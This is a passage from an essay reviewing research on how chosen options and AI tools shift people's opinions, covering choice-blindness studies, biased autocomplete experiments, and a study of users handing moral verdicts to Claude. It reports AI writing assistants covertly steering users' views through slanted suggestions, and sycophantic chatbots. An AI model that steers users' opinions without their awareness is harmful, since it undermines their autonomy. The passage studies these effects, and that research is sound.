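A few minutes later, opinions on the altered statements had moved towards the false answer by about 13 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second, compared with opinions on the unaltered ones. After a week, about 5 and 7 points of that shift remained. These averages include the altered answers that people had corrected. Of the altered answers they had accepted, 41% in the first experiment and 47% in the second were on the opposite side of the scale from the original a week later, compared with 12% and 17% of unaltered answers. But people mostly accepted changes to opinions they had been less sure of, so comparing all altered answers with unaltered ones is fairer.

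Strandberg and colleagues asked half the participants to give reasons for their answers and the other half only to confirm them. Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who argued for it moved about ten points further. This is some evidence that people can talk themselves into a view, but it is weakened by the fact that people who had to give reasons also corrected more of the altered answers, which left a different mix of people among those who accepted them. Across all the altered answers, giving reasons added only about three points, and the difference wasn't statistically significant in either experiment.

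Chatbots don't usually lie to users about which draft they picked, but Johansson and colleagues suggest a more ordinary way for the same thing to happen. Someone who slightly prefers A may choose B by chance, then conclude from her choice that she likes B. A default or a "recommended" label could start the same process. An assistant that keeps notes on its users might strengthen the effect if, based on one click, it told the woman months later that she prefers warm refusals.

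### Suggestions that appear while people write

Autocomplete lets writers choose between accepting a suggested phrase and continuing to type. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

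In March 2026, several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published two further experiments in *Science Advances*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports the results. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing and could accept about 24 words at a time by pressing the tab key. Afterwards, their opinions were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who had written unaided. Reading a list of the assistant's arguments before writing had a smaller effect on another group.

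About 30% of the participants who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. But they chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may have differed from the other participants to begin with.

The second experiment addressed this kind of problem by measuring participants' opinions weeks before they wrote. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The opinions of people who received suggestions moved towards the assistant's position, while those of the control group did not change.

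Most people who saw the biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. A person who knows that a tool is biased but is sure it hasn't affected her still doesn't know why she holds her opinion. A warning alone may therefore not satisfy the tests of autonomy based on what she would think if she understood the influence.

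*Reactive Writers* (2026) helps explain how people can feel in control throughout. Participants knew they could reject or edit any suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The writer was judging whether each point was true, and all of them were, but together they were slanted because the assistant never suggested other true points.

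Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or had the assistant's arguments fresh in mind when surveyed. If the last explanation is right, the effect might fade as people forget the arguments. Both experiments measured opinions only shortly after the writing task.

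Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out that even a modest effect could matter if many people use the same biased model. Half a point is a large effect for one short essay, but these suggestions were deliberately biased, and an ordinary assistant's bias may be weaker or vary between essays.

### Asking a chatbot who is right

Some users ask an assistant directly what they ought to think. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Among other things, they looked for users handing over their moral judgments, for example by repeatedly asking whether they or their partner was in the wrong. Severe cases made up between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. In the severe and moderate cases, users nearly always asked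 for the verdict themselves and rarely disputed it.

Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in that sample where a user had demonstrably adopted a value judgment at odds with their own values. But they could detect this only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation, so they would have missed someone who changed her mind about a friend because of Claude and regretted it a month later.

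The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations in which users risked handing over their judgment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that a user had actually made a judgment against their own values, partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs. The higher ratings may mean that users like being told what to think in ways they would later regret, or that they have a settled wish to defer on some questions.

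The ratings can't show whether the influence lasts, because people give them around the time of the conversation. A developer who trains on them would be training on what users approve of that day, whether or not they still approve a week later.

### How long the effects last

In the original free-choice design, a lasting gap between ratings of the chosen and rejected options is no evidence of a lasting change in preference. The artefact Chen and Risen identified wouldn't fade with time, since a second rating reflects the person's true liking whenever she gives it. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two experiments that predate their criticism, one in which the gap between ratings of books persisted 30 minutes after the choice, and another in which ratings of jobs were back to normal after 90 minutes.

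Johansson and colleagues cite the longest follow-up, which lasted three years, as evidence that some changes persist that long after a blind choice. Izuma and Murayama are more doubtful, because people made the comparison choice three years after the original one, and the researchers didn't report a significant difference between the two conditions at that point.

Strandberg and colleagues found that part of the shift in political opinions remained after a week, but they mention an earlier experiment with faces in which the effect of a swap had disappeared within a week. Shifts in political opinions may last longer because people have arguments to remember, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

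Even an influence that fades could build up if an assistant renewed it often enough. Suppose each week's use moves someone's opinion by 10 points, and half of the accumulated shift wears off before the next week. The total shift is 10 points after the first week's use, 15 after the second and 17.5 after the third, and it approaches 20. But people might get used to the suggestions or start to resist them. Dolan notes that researchers don't yet know whether repeated use of a biased writing assistant compounds the effect.

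Longer experiments with chatbots have begun, but they concern a different preference, which is whether people would rather turn to an AI or a person. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks, and the researchers asked weekly whether they would rather get advice from an AI or a person. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI once were more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next conversation. The researchers recognised that this might not last, and ran a month-long experiment with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI every day.

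These studies concern whether people want to go back to the chatbot, but they don't test whether people come to want the kinds of options it offers. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people different menus for several months. For instance, some people's menus could always include a blunt draft, while others' never would. Everyone would then be asked to write a refusal without a menu.
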